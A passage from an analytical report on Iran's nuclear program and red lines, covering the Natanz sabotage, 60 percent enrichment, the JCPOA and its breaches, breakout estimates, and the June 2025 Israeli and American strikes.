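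The second explosion, on 11 April 2021, cut power to the underground enrichment halls and damaged centrifuges there. Estimates of the damage varied. Abbas Araghchi, Iran's chief negotiator, said 60 machines might need replacing, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Iran steps up nuclear activity following attack on its Natanz facility*, while the *New York Times* cited intelligence officials who thought restoring production could take nine months. Israel neither confirmed nor denied a role, but AFP's *Iran says 60% enrichment response to Israel's 'nuclear terrorism'* (2021) noted that Israeli public radio was reporting a sabotage operation. Iran named a suspect who it said had fled the country before the blast.

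Two days after the explosion, Araghchi announced that Iran would enrich uranium to 60 percent, three times its previous highest level, and add 1,000 centrifuges with 50 percent more capacity. The Media Line's *Iran Enriching Uranium to 60% as Natanz Saboteur Identified* reported that by the following weekend the IAEA had confirmed the enrichment was under way. Iran could start so quickly because it used an above-ground pilot plant, which the explosion had apparently spared.

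Iranian officials gave more than one reason for enriching uranium to 60%. President Rouhani told Israel it was "the response to your malice." Araghchi said Iran needed the material to make medical isotopes. A week later the government said it had wanted to show its technical capacity and could quickly reverse the step if the United States lifted sanctions, according to Reuters' *Iran says 60% enrichment meant to show nuclear prowess, is reversible* (2021). Iran and the other parties were then negotiating in Vienna over a return to the 2015 agreement, which the United States had left. Iran International's *Rouhani Calls 60% Enrichment 'Answer To Evil-Doing'* quotes Rouhani accusing Israel of wanting to "empty our hands" in those talks.

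*Why is Iran producing 60 per cent-enriched uranium?*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, supports the political explanation. Iran had no realistic civilian use for the material. Its centrifuges were probably arranged to enrich in stages, from 20 to 60 percent and from 60 to 90, so 60 percent was the last stage before weapons-grade. SIPRI read the choice as a message that Iran had gone as far as it could without making weapons-grade uranium. Iran also cut production within the first week, from 9 grams an hour to a planned 5, apparently so that it could use the leftover uranium to make more at 20 percent. At 5 grams an hour, it would have needed about a year to accumulate the 42 kilograms of 60 percent uranium that contain 25 kilograms of U-235. The early slowdown makes it unlikely that Iran was rushing to build a bomb.

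SIPRI thought the material could not be used in a practical weapon, though Brewer allows that it could be used in a crude one. Iran might eventually have taken the step as a bargaining move, and the December law shows that it was already moving toward higher enrichment. But the two-day interval and Rouhani's words make it hard to doubt that the explosion determined when Iran acted.

### Unclaimed attacks as warnings

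A threat can deter only if the other side knows what to avoid, and Stuxnet could not make this clear while it worked as intended. An attack that its victim mistakes for an accident is brute force in Schelling's sense, and according to Aanonsen, managers at Natanz blamed the breakages on human error.

Iran's leaders eventually learned of the sabotage and rarely hesitated over whom to blame, so the saboteurs' failure to claim responsibility was less of an obstacle than the lack of stated terms. No one told Iran that the killings would stop if it held its enrichment to some level, and the timing of the attacks suggested no such bargain. Stuxnet struck when Iran was enriching only to about 3.5 percent and Israel had not yet stated its red line. The explosion of April 2021 could have looked like a penalty for Iran's return to 20 percent enrichment, but it also came five days into negotiations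 about returning to the old limits. An Iranian official could as easily have concluded that Israel was punishing Iran for negotiating. Davenport, Masterson and Kim think the saboteurs were perhaps trying to derail the talks.

The attacks did show, more generally, that Iran's enemies could get inside its best-guarded plant and reach its senior scientists. That may have made Iranian leaders take Israeli threats more seriously. But the attacks did not show them how to be safe, and a red line needs to give that assurance.

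Ambiguity was useful because a government that has not been openly attacked can choose not to retaliate. Jason Healey and Robert Jervis, whom Aanonsen discusses, describe cyber operations as a possible way to release pressure between states that might otherwise use force. Lindsay similarly argues that cyberattacks appeal most when fear of open war still deters both sides. None of these attacks led to open war at the time. The attackers gained that safety by not stating things that a red line has to make clear.

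### What the delay was worth

In *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks* (January 2011), Albright and Stricker expected Iran's technical problems to allow more time for diplomacy and make military strikes less imminent. But Iran demanded an end to sanctions before it would negotiate, and talks with six powers that month achieved nothing. The interim agreement came almost four years after the breakages at Natanz. By the Cato Institute's figures, Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium had meanwhile grown from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. The Carnegie Endowment's *Iran's Nuclear Odyssey* (2013) judged that sabotage, sanctions, threats and negotiation had together "at best delayed" Iran's progress.

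The delay may have had more effect on Israel's decisions than on Iran's enrichment at Natanz. Bush had wanted an alternative to an Israeli air strike, and in January 2011 Meir Dagan, who had just retired as head of the Israeli intelligence service Mossad, said that malfunctions had put an Iranian bomb off until at least 2015. He later qualified the estimate. If beliefs like his helped to restrain Israel, sabotage gained a little time even where it barely reduced Iran's uranium production, but by November Barak was warning of the zone of immunity. Barzashka pointed out that these beliefs also carried a risk, because Iran could advance quietly while outsiders thought the program had suffered a major setback.

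She went further and argued that Stuxnet benefited Iran on balance, partly because it taught Iran to protect its plants. But some of the hardening that people attribute to sabotage began before the sabotage could have caused it. Iran was building Fordow under a mountain before the centrifuges at Natanz broke, and it announced ten more enrichment plants soon after Fordow was exposed in 2009. It also said that it would not tell inspectors about the new plants until they were nearly finished. Fear of bombing explains these decisions at least as well as sabotage does. As far as anyone can tell, Stuxnet also did not cause Iran to start enriching uranium to 20 percent in February 2010, since Iran had a reactor to fuel and the worm was not publicly discovered until months later.

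The case that sabotage provoked Iran is much stronger for 2020 and 2021. Iran built the mountain workshop to replace a building that saboteurs had destroyed, and 60 percent enrichment came two days after an explosion. Sabotage in those years probably set back Iran's centrifuge work by months, but it also gave Iran's leaders an occasion to start making uranium enriched to 60 percent, which Iran had never made before. Its stock of that uranium later grew to hundreds of kilograms.

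## The 2015 agreement and the limits crossed without a strike

In July 2015, Iran concluded the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (JCPOA) with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The agreement limited nearly everything that determines breakout time, whereas Netanyahu's 2012 red line had covered one stock of uranium. It capped enrichment at 3.67 percent. Iran was already breaking the agreement when it began enriching uranium to 60 percent in April 2021.

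### From a threat to measured limits

The agreement barred Iran for 15 years from enriching uranium above 3.67 percent, holding more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium gas, or enriching at Fordow, the plant under the mountain. For ten years Iran could install no more than 5,060 basic centrifuges at Natanz. The 300 kilograms included "the equivalent in other chemical forms," so oxide powder now counted toward the limit, a question on which Yadlin and Netanyahu had disagreed in 2013. Iran also had to turn its remaining oxide enriched to 20 percent into reactor fuel.

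The permitted stock contained about 203 kilograms of uranium, of which about 7.4 kilograms was U-235, less than a third of what the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb. Iran would therefore have had to start mostly from natural uranium to break out. By Heinonen's figures, that would have taken 5,060 basic centrifuges about a year.

American negotiators had chosen the one-year figure as their target. In the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), Jon Wolfsthal, an Obama administration official, explains that it was meant to leave time for an international response. A State Department official added that the figure was "helpful in explaining the deal and selling it politically." The target applied only to Iran's declared plants, although the US government had long thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones.

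The inspection rules dealt with secret plants. A secret plant would need a supply of uranium and centrifuges, so the IAEA would monitor Iran's uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and the main moving parts of its centrifuges for 20 years. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to sites that a state has not declared as nuclear. It promised not to do any work that could contribute to a nuclear explosive, including work on uranium metal.

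The penalty for a breach was the return of UN sanctions. A complaint could pass through a joint commission, foreign ministers and an advisory board in about 35 days. The sanctions would then return unless the Security Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted, so a single permanent member could restore them with its veto. The procedure would take about two months of the one-year breakout time, leaving the other governments ten months to try something else.

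Iran also said how it would respond if the other parties broke their word. If they restored sanctions, it would treat that as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part."

### The American withdrawal and the first breaches

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions. In remarks collected in the United States Institute of Peace's *Exiting the Deal Part 1*, he said that even a fully compliant Iran could soon be on the verge of a breakout. The White House said that the agreement had at best delayed Iran's ability to pursue nuclear weapons. The objection had some merit, since the limits were due to start expiring in January 2026 and breakout time would then have shortened. But breakout time had already fallen to between three and six months by mid-2020, so the withdrawal brought the problem forward by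 more than five years.

Rouhani said he would try to save the agreement with the remaining powers, but that Iran was prepared to restart its nuclear work if this failed, according to Illinois Public Media's *Trump*. Netanyahu thanked Trump for his "courageous leadership."

Iran began abandoning its commitments step by step on 8 May 2019, a year after Trump's announcement, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Inspectors verified the first activities beyond the limits that July. *Seeing Red in Trump's Iran Strategy*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, judged that Iran's early steps did not merit a red line or a military response. It interpreted them as a sign that Iran would seek its own leverage against sanctions. It also noted that the administration, a year after giving up a set of precise red lines, had begun to lay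 the groundwork for "its first real redline."

### The record to May 2025

The table lists the breaches from 2019 onward. The uranium stock figures come from the IAEA, some of them through reports by NEWS.am, the Taipei Times (2022), Schultheis's *UN Agency* (2022), Israel National News, and Reuters' *Iran's stock of near-bomb-grade uranium grows sharply, IAEA reports show*. They give the weight of the uranium without the fluorine in the gas.

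| Date | Level reached and stock held | Estimated breakout time | Monitoring | Threat or response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | First verified breaches | About a year in May, then falling | Agreement's inspections continue | US sanctions already restored |
| January to April 2021 | 20 percent from January, 60 percent from April | | Agreement's extra inspections end on 23 February | Sabotage at Natanz; talks on reviving the agreement |
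| September 2021 | 84 kg at 20 percent, 10 kg at 60 percent | | IAEA lacks access to its monitoring equipment | Biden has promised that Iran will get no weapon |
| March to June 2022 | 182 kg, then 238 kg, at 20 percent | As little as one week | Iran removes the agreement's surveillance equipment in June | No open attack |
| September to November 2022 | 56 kg, then 62 kg, at 60 percent; Fordow starts making it | | | No open attack |
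| January to February 2023 | Particles at up to 83.7 percent | 12 days | Undeclared change at Fordow | More inspections; Israel calls for UN sanctions and a "credible military option" |
| November 2023 | 128 kg at 60 percent | Weeks | | No open attack |
| Late 2024 | 182 kg at 60 percent; faster production from 5 December | Under two weeks for five or six bombs | | Israel bombs air defenses and missile plants in October |
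| February 2025 | 275 kg at 60 percent, 607 kg at 20 percent | | | US intelligence concludes that Israel is considering strikes on nuclear sites |
| May 2025 | 409 kg at 60 percent, 275 kg at 20 percent | Probably less than one week | IAEA says it cannot restore its record of centrifuge production | US and Iran hold talks |

The breakout estimates do not fall smoothly, because several bodies made them on different assumptions. The State Department estimated one week in March 2022, and the Defense Intelligence Agency gave nearly the same figure three years later. After 2022, breakout time could hardly get shorter, so it no longer reflected what Iran was doing. The number of bombs that Iran's uranium could supply was still rising. In September 2022, according to Reuters' *Iran Has Enough Uranium Near Weapons-Grade for a Bomb, IAEA Report Shows* (2022), the 60 percent stock had reached one bomb's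 worth, about 42 kilograms. By May 2025 it was nearly ten times that amount. The Arms Control Association's *The Status of Iran's Nuclear Program* reflected this growth by estimating how long Iran would need to produce enough material for five or six bombs.

Inspectors lost much more access to some parts of the program than to others. After February 2021 they could no longer monitor the production of centrifuge parts or ore concentrate, or visit Natanz and Fordow daily on request. They still measured every batch of gas enriched to 60 percent that Iran declared, once it had left the centrifuges. Outsiders therefore knew the size of Iran's most dangerous stock quite precisely, but they could not rule out a secret plant because they did not know how many centrifuges Iran had built.

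On 21 January 2023, inspectors at Fordow found that Iran had set up two cascades of advanced centrifuges in a way "substantially different" from what it had declared, according to Ynet's *Uranium particles enriched to near weapons-grade found in Iran, UN report confirms*. Samples taken the next day contained particles enriched to 83.7 percent. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Chief Sounds Alarm on Iran Nuclear Progress* reports that the agency called Iran's failure to give notice "inconsistent" with its safeguards obligations. An Iranian spokesman played down the particles. The samples showed only traces of this material, and the IAEA's May 2025 inventory lists no uranium enriched above 60 percent.

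The agency said the episode proved its ability to detect changes "in a timely manner" (quoted in L'Orient Today). It reported to member states 37 days after the sampling. Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, calculated that Iran could by then break out in 12 days. Inspectors noticed the altered cascades well before the laboratory found the particles, but that depended on someone visiting at the right time.

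On 5 December 2024 Iran began feeding two cascades at Fordow with uranium enriched to 20 percent instead of 5 percent, a change that needed no new centrifuges. For every 1,000 atoms of the original natural uranium, Iran then had to remove about 23 more to reach 60 percent, instead of about 128. Fordow's output of 60 percent uranium rose to more than 34 kilograms a month, enough for a bomb about every five weeks. In the autumn of 2023, Iran's entire stock of 60 percent uranium had grown by only 6.7 kilograms between two quarterly reports.

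### Passing the amount of 2012

Netanyahu's line was about 200 to 250 kilograms of gas enriched to 20 percent, which contains 135 to 169 kilograms of uranium. Iran had 84 kilograms of uranium at that level in September 2021 and 182 in March 2022, so it crossed the line between those dates. Israel did not openly attack. Netanyahu was in opposition at the time, so he did not have to make the public retreat that commentators had predicted in 2012.

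By February 2025 Iran held 607 kilograms of 20 percent uranium, about four times the amount he had called decisive. Over the next three months this stock fell by more than half because Iran was enriching it to 60 percent. A government that watched only the 20 percent stock would have seen Iran move back toward the line while it was producing near-weapons-grade material faster than ever before.

### How states get around red lines

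The political scientist Dan Altman studies how states make gains against rivals without provoking a war. He identifies four weaknesses in red lines that a challenger can exploit: a line may be arbitrary, imprecise, unverifiable or incomplete. An incomplete line leaves another route to much the same end.

Netanyahu's line was incomplete because it did not limit centrifuges or the smaller quantities of 60 percent uranium that would also be enough for a bomb. It was also somewhat arbitrary, since nothing physical changes when a stock goes from 249 kilograms to 251. Later American statements were too imprecise to show how many kilograms were too many. President Joe Biden promised in June 2021 that Iran would "never get a nuclear weapon on my watch." His envoy, Robert Malley, said in a statement discussed in Brewer and Miller's *A Redline for Iran?* that Washington would not "sit idly by" if Iran's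 advances came "too close for comfort." A line at weaponization is precise enough in principle but hard to verify.

The JCPOA was much better designed. Its limits were exact and covered the main routes to a bomb, and inspectors could check most of them. Iran still got past them with salami tactics, a series of small breaches. The exact limits made even a small breach undeniable, but no government was going to bomb Iran over the first few kilograms of enriched uranium above the 300-kilogram limit.

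Altman's data on territory include only a few cases of repeated small seizures since 1918, so states do not usually find this method easy. It probably suits enrichment better than land, since no neighbor loses anything on a particular day and the enriching state can offer to reverse each step. Altman also warns against assuming that a state crossed a line because the line was weak. Iran may have had reasons strong enough to cross a stronger one. In 2019 it wanted relief from sanctions, and in April 2021 it was responding to an explosion at Natanz.

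### Why no open strike came

Iran's early breaches gave little reason to attack. Iran was using them to bargain for sanctions relief, so bombing would have destroyed a deal that still seemed available. Hope for a deal lasted a long time, and governments were negotiating over the program when Iran reached 60 percent enrichment in 2021 and again when its stock reached 409 kilograms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran is boosting its enriched uranium stockpile, UN watchdog says* said the report of the 409-kilogram stock came at a "sensitive time" for Trump's effort to get a new agreement.

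The longer the negotiations went on, the less a restored agreement could achieve. State Department officials said that even a full return to the old limits would no longer restore a one-year breakout time, because Iran had learned from running better centrifuges. Destroying the surplus stock and machines would not have removed that knowledge. This loss built up gradually rather than on any particular day.

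War would have brought immediate losses. In October 2024 Iran fired a large barrage of ballistic missiles at Israel, and Israel replied with its largest direct attack on Iran until then. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Are Iran’s Nuclear and Missile Capabilities?*, the Israeli attack targeted air defenses and missile factories, and some reports said it also targeted a building at Parchin where scientists may have been doing weapons research. Israel did not attack the enrichment plants, even though it was already bombing the country.

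American officials also believed they would have warning. In August 2024 a spokesperson for the intelligence agencies said the agencies could detect an Iranian effort to build a weapon. A 2025 assessment stated that Iran was not building one and that Khamenei had not reauthorized the program he suspended in 2003. On that evidence, Iran had not crossed the American red line, and officials could put off the decision to attack because they expected to detect a crossing.

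No government formally declared a new line to replace the 2012 one. But once Iran had enriched uranium to 20 percent and then 60 percent without open war, only 90 percent enrichment and weaponization remained as obvious stopping points before a bomb. Some Americans wanted an explicit line restored. In the summer of 2024, JINSA's *Blocking the Breakout* urged Washington to "identify, declare, and enforce" one, after US intelligence reported that Iran was better placed to produce a device if it chose to.

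### Lost credibility or a later line

The American Interest's *Why “Red Lines” Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* argues that red lines that keep shifting destroy the credibility of the governments that draw them. The years after 2021 seem to support this. Iran passed the 2012 amount, then started making 60 percent uranium at Fordow, where the agreement had banned enrichment, and then multiplied its output. None of these steps drew the kind of response that Israel had once threatened. If Iranian leaders were testing how far they could go, they had little reason to stop.

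The alternative is that Washington, at least, had only ever been willing to go to war over a bomb. Obama had refused to set a limit on enrichment, and Biden's promise also concerned a weapon, so Iran's enrichment could hardly damage American credibility. Iran also made no stock of 90 percent uranium in the four years after it reached 60 percent, although for most of that time it could have produced enough for a bomb within weeks.

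This restraint may reflect a belief that a weapon would bring an attack, but it has other possible explanations. *Red Lines and Black Boxes* (2025), an opinion essay by the anthropologist Siamak Naficy in Small Wars Journal, argues that until recently Iran's goal was to be a threshold state. A state with that goal would stop short of 90 percent even without a threat. Lebovic's *Red Lines and Green Lights* (2016) complained that policy toward Iran paid too much attention to tangible limits and too little to what Iran wanted. Iran's restraint supports his complaint, because even with exact figures for the stock, we cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

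The later line is the better account for the United States, but it fits Israel poorly. Hymans and Gratias observed that Netanyahu's position treated a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium as essentially the same as a bomb. By that standard, Iran had the equivalent of one bomb in 2022 and almost ten in May 2025. Israel had returned to sabotage in 2020 and 2021 and kept talking about a military option, but it had not enforced the limit its prime minister drew at the UN. That limit had lost its force, though the general threat to attack may have kept some.

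Iran had reason to discount that threat after crossing so many limits without being attacked, but the absence of strikes was mainly evidence of how risky an attack would have been for Israel at the time. The damage to Iran's air defenses in October 2024 reduced that risk, a change that the figures in the IAEA's reports would not have reflected. By February 2025, US intelligence had concluded that Israel was considering strikes on the nuclear sites within the year.

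## The strikes of June 2025

By early 2025 Israel was asking the United States to help it attack Iran. Just Security's *Why War?* recounts that Netanyahu and his officials presented their intelligence on Iran to President Trump in the Oval Office on 4 February. By mid-February American officers had worked with Israeli officers to draft three options. The United States could supply intelligence and refueling for an Israeli attack, the two air forces could strike together, or American bombers could lead with Israel in support. In April Netanyahu asked for bombs that could reach the Fordow plant, which lies under a mountain. Trump refused, and American officials pressed Israel to wait while they negotiated.

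### The deadline and the demand for zero enrichment

In March Trump had written to Khamenei proposing talks and warning of consequences if Iran refused and kept advancing its program. Axios' *Trump's letter to Iran included 2-month deadline for new nuclear deal* (2025) reports that the letter allowed two months for a deal, but that it was unclear whether the time ran from the letter's delivery or from the start of talks. The letter reached Tehran in mid-March and talks began on 12 April, so the deadline could have fallen in mid-May or mid-June. Mid-May passed without an attack. NewsX (2025) counted from the first talks, and Trump apparently did too. Hours after Israel attacked, he posted that he had given Iran 60 days and "Today is day 61" (L'Orient Today, *Trump says he had given Iran 60-day ultimatum*).

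In *How Israel's Operation Rising Lion Dismantled Iran from Within*, a Hudson Institute report that celebrates the attack, Riboua argues that Tehran took the deadline for a political signal. If so, confusion over when the countdown started probably contributed, and it fell short of MIRI's condition that a red line be clearly communicated.

The American demand also shifted. Mike Waltz, Trump's national security adviser, said in March that Iran had to give up enrichment altogether, along with its missiles. In mid-April Steve Witkoff, the lead American negotiator, suggested that Iran might keep enriching up to 3.67 percent, the limit in the 2015 agreement. He reversed himself the next day, and in May he called any enrichment an American red line.

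Earlier presidents had drawn the American red line at a nuclear weapon, which Iran did not have. The new line was at uranium enrichment, which Iran had been doing since 2006. The new threat was therefore meant to make Iran stop something it was already doing. Such threats, known as compellence, fail more often than they work.

Iran had already rejected the demand. In March its UN mission said Iran might discuss concerns about military uses of the program but would never negotiate over dismantling it. Naficy, in Small Wars Journal, calls giving up enrichment on Iranian soil the regime's own red line. By his figures, the program supplies about 1 percent of Iran's electricity and has cost many billions of dollars in spending and lost revenue. He concludes that Iran's leaders valued it mainly as proof that nobody could dictate to them, and that each new threat therefore made a concession look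 more like surrender. If he is right, no level of enrichment on Iranian soil could have satisfied both governments, and 60 days was very little time to change either one's mind.

### The board's finding of 12 June

On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations for the first time in 20 years. According to DW, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 members abstained and two did not vote, which leaves 19 of the 35 members in favor.

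The finding mostly concerned a secret program that ran until the early 2000s. In the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the board cited three sites that Iran had never declared and that inspectors had linked to the program. Since 2019, Iran had failed to explain the uranium traces found there. Iran had kept material or contaminated equipment from the program at one of the sites, Turquzabad, until 2018, and the agency did not know where it had gone. The board concluded that inspectors could not rule out diversion to weapons, but it did not find that Iran was building a bomb. It put off deciding when to report Iran formally to the Security Council and endorsed the talks between Iran and the United States.

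Iran responded the same day by expanding the program, and its government said the vote had left it no choice. It told the IAEA that it would set up a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and replace older centrifuges in six cascades at Fordow with a more advanced model. The agency arranged to inspect the new plant on 13 June but had to cancel when the attack began. Grossi later said the plant might be "simply an empty hall," according to Dawn. Cyprus Mail's *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan* (2026) reported that the agency still did not know the plant's exact location in February 2026. Iran had been refusing to apply the rule requiring states to tell inspectors early about planned plants, so work at the site could have begun well before the announcement.

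### The Israeli and American attacks

Israel attacked at about 3 a.m. on 13 June. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive*, some 200 fighter jets used more than 330 weapons against over 100 targets in the opening attacks. The attacks killed Mohammad Bagheri, chief of staff of Iran's armed forces, Hossein Salami, commander of the Revolutionary Guards, and several other senior officers. Israel also targeted at least 14 nuclear scientists. Riboua reports that Israeli agents had hidden drones and explosives inside Iran, some of them near Tehran, so part of the first attack came from inside the country.

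Over 12 days the Israeli air force flew about 1,500 sorties and lost no piloted aircraft. Much of the campaign targeted missile launchers, missile factories, air defenses and headquarters. The table shows what Israel and the United States attacked at the main nuclear sites.

| Site | Israeli attacks | American attack of 22 June |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz | Above-ground pilot plant, where Iran enriched to 60 percent; power supply; underground halls | Two 30,000-pound penetrating bombs |
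| Fordow | Nothing until 23 June, then access roads and an entrance | Twelve 30,000-pound penetrating bombs |
| Isfahan | Four facilities on 13 June; six more buildings and a centrifuge workshop on the night of 20 June | More than two dozen cruise missiles; tunnel entrances also hit |
| Tehran and Karaj | Three buildings for making centrifuge parts; several sites tied to weapons research | None |
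| Arak | Unfinished reactor and heavy water plant | None |

Israel targeted weaponization as well as enrichment. Its aircraft hit the headquarters of SPND, the successor to Iran's old weapons program, on three nights. They also bombed Sanjarian, where the old program had worked on the explosive system that sets off a bomb. In 2012 Netanyahu had said that nobody could count on finding such places. By 2025 Israel was confident enough in its intelligence to attack several suspected weaponization sites, though it may have missed others.

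Israel's bombs could not reach the Fordow plant, which is deep inside a mountain. The heaviest penetrating bomb available to its air force weighs about 5,000 pounds and can get through some 100 feet of earth. Early on 22 June, seven American B-2 bombers attacked Fordow and Natanz with bombs weighing about 30,000 pounds each, while a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Disputes began almost immediately over how much of the program the bombs had destroyed and where the enriched uranium had gone.

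Iran answered the Israeli attack by launching more than 100 drones and then ballistic missiles at Israel, which retaliated by bombing gas refineries and fuel depots. After the American strikes, Iran fired missiles at the Al Udeid air base in Qatar, which American forces use. Naficy calls Iran's responses to the United States mild, largely symbolic and announced in advance, the behavior of a government that wanted to be seen retaliating without starting a larger war. A ceasefire was due to begin at 7 a.m. Israel time on 24 June. Iran launched several missiles after that hour, Israel bombed a radar station near Tehran, and Netanyahu agreed to Trump's request not to strike further. Iran's government later reported more than 1,000 dead, and Israel reported about 30.

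### What the two allies thought Iran was doing

In his address on the first night, which appears in Israel Hayom's *Netanyahu's historic words* (2025), Netanyahu said that Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs. He said that in recent months it had begun, for the first time, to take steps to turn the uranium into weapons, and that it might have a bomb in a year or within a few months.

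Eleven weeks earlier, Tulsi Gabbard (2025), the American director of national intelligence, had given senators a different account in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement for the SSCI*. She said that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that Khamenei had not authorized one. She also said that Iranians were openly discussing nuclear weapons after decades of taboo, which had probably emboldened officials who wanted them. Trump said in June that she was wrong and that Iran was "very close."

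Some of this disagreement arose because people meant different dates. FactCheck.org's *Trump, Gabbard Comments on Iran Nuclear Capability* (2025) collected several estimates, including one that General Michael Kurilla, the American commander for the Middle East, gave the Senate on 10 June. Lillis and Cohen's *Israel says Iran was racing toward a bomb* (2025) reported the longest estimate.

| What Iran would have | Time needed | Source of the estimate |
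|---|---|---|
| Weapons-grade uranium for one bomb | About a week | Kurilla |
| Weapons-grade uranium for up to ten bombs | Three weeks | Kurilla |
| A crude nuclear device | Several more months | Daryl Kimball, Arms Control Association |
| A bomb, type unspecified | A few months to a year | Netanyahu |
| A weapon it could deliver to a chosen target | Up to three years | US assessment, in Lillis and Cohen |

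Netanyahu's estimate of months and the Americans' estimate of three years can both be true, because a crude device may take months while a warhead small enough for a missile takes far longer. Gabbard's office similarly argued that a country could be very close to a bomb without building one. A senior American official quoted by KRDO said that Iran had everything it needed if it wanted a bomb.

Israel and the United States disagreed about whether Iran had started work on a weapon. The Israeli military said that Iranian scientists were secretly carrying out a plan to develop every component of one. *Israel Built Its Case for War with Iran on New Intelligence* (Ward, Seligman and Volz, 2025) reported that Israel told U.S. officials about renewed research, including on an explosive trigger, but that they were not persuaded. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* says the shared intelligence covered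 experiments with high explosives and gatherings of nuclear scientists, and attributes the allies' differing assessments partly to their different tolerance for risk. Western intelligence officials had told the Institute for Science and International Security in September 2024 that work at Sanjarian had resumed and sped up.

However, the IAEA wrote on 31 May that it had no credible indications of a continuing, undeclared weapons program, though it worried about former officials' boasts that Iran could build a bomb. CBS News reported that US intelligence summaries from the days before and after the American strikes still showed no Iranian decision to rush to build a weapon. Shortly before those strikes, Gabbard moved closer to Trump's position by saying that Iran could produce weapons within weeks, but that too was a statement about Iran's capability.

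According to Just Security, the main question was how much Khamenei's approval mattered. If scientists could finish most of the components without a formal order, the order would come too late to be a useful warning, and a red line drawn at the decision would protect nobody. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, took this view. He compared Iran to a football team that marches 99 yards down the field and then claims to have no intention of scoring. The comparison assumes that Iran wanted a bomb. A state that was hedging, as Brewer describes Iran, would want to stop just short of one and stay there, and Iran had stayed near that point for about three years. Israel has kept most of its evidence secret, and the American agencies that saw some of it were unconvinced. The public record makes a fair case that some Iranians were working to shorten the path to a bomb, but it does not show that Iran's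 leaders had decided to build one.

### Why June 2025

It is hard to identify a red line that Iran crossed just before the attack. Iran had passed the limit Netanyahu set in 2012 for its enriched uranium more than three years earlier, and it had not produced 90 percent uranium. The announcements of 12 June came too late to have caused an operation on this scale, since officers had been drafting plans since February. The stock of 60 percent uranium kept growing and reached an estimated 441 kilograms on 13 June, but nobody had set that amount as a limit. Only Trump's deadline matches the timing of the attack, and it limited the length of negotiations without setting a figure for the program itself.

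New intelligence explains more, because it gave Israeli leaders a reason to think that waiting was dangerous. They may have believed it even if the Americans did not. But Israel had presented its assessment to Trump four months before it attacked, and the resumed work at Sanjarian had come to light before that. A government that believed a bomb was weeks away would be unlikely to wait that long.

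The third possibility is that an attack had become less risky for Israel. Hezbollah's rockets in Lebanon had long been Iran's best means of punishing Israel for a strike. In September 2024 Israel blew up the group's pagers, killing dozens of people and injuring thousands, and over that autumn it killed Hezbollah's leaders and destroyed many of its missiles. In October Israeli aircraft hit Iran's air defenses, including its Russian-made S-300 batteries, and the mixers it used to make solid missile fuel. In December Bashar al-Assad, Iran's ally in Syria, fell from power, and Iran lost its main supply route to Lebanon. Gabbard told the Senate in March 2025 that the Gaza war had degraded both Iran's defenses and its allies.

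Israel also expected an attack to become more dangerous again. Its intelligence agencies found that Iran had quickly repaired its missile factories, and they estimated that its arsenal would grow from about 2,500 ballistic missiles to 8,000 within two years. (Netanyahu used much higher figures in public.) This was a version of Barak's zone of immunity, in which missiles rather than mountains would protect the nuclear program. The same reasoning would have favored an early attack even if Iran had not expanded enrichment or taken any other step toward a bomb.

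General Eyal Zamir, the chief of the Israeli military, cited the missiles, the weakened allies and the nuclear advances together. These reasons probably explain different parts of the decision. Fear of a bomb explains why Israel had wanted to attack the program for well over a decade. The changes of 2024 best explain why it acted in 2025 and not in 2022, when Iran already had enough 60 percent enriched uranium for a bomb. But Iran's defenses had been weak since October, so their weakness cannot explain why Israel waited another eight months. American pressure to wait probably can, and the end of Trump's 60 days weakened the case for waiting. Trump called the attack "excellent" the next morning. By 22 June Israel had cleared much of Iran's air defense, which made the American mission far safer than it would have been in April.

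This result fits poorly with a theory of red lines. The best predictors of the attack were Israel's opportunities and the patience of its ally, the United States, and Iran could not have inferred either from the size of its own stockpile.

### Preemption, prevention and the law

Israel's attack was preventive, although Zamir called it a "preemptive blow" and Netanyahu quoted the old precept about rising first against someone who comes to kill you. Neither man claimed that Iran was about to use a nuclear weapon, since it did not have one. In the same speech, Netanyahu said that the hardest decision for any leader is to stop a danger "before it fully materializes," which describes prevention. The American attack was also preventive, because Kurilla had told the Senate less than two weeks earlier that Khamenei had not decided to build a bomb.

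The law treats preemptive and preventive strikes differently. The UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defense "if an armed attack occurs," and many lawyers, though not all, accept that a state may also act against an imminent attack. The usual test comes from a nineteenth-century dispute between the United States and Britain over the steamer *Caroline*. It requires the need for force to be so urgent that the state has no other means and no time to deliberate. Under a strict reading, a program months or years from a usable weapon does not meet that test, particularly when negotiators were due to meet within days.

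Critics could also cite precedent. The UN Security Council condemned Israel for bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. On 13 June Grossi reminded the IAEA's board that past resolutions by the agency's member states hold that an armed attack on nuclear facilities devoted to peaceful purposes violates the UN Charter. Israel's supporters can reply that the board had declared the day before that the agency could not vouch that Iran's program was peaceful. In a response that the IAEA circulated, Iran maintained that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid 60 percent enrichment and that inspectors were monitoring all of it.

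One of the two main defenses of the attack is that Israel and Iran were already at war. Iran had fired missiles at Israel in April and October 2024 and had armed Hamas and Hezbollah, so on this view the June 2025 strikes continued an existing conflict and needed no new justification. Israel would then not have to show that an Iranian attack was imminent. But the two countries had not attacked each other directly for about eight months, and the same argument would allow Iran to attack Israel.

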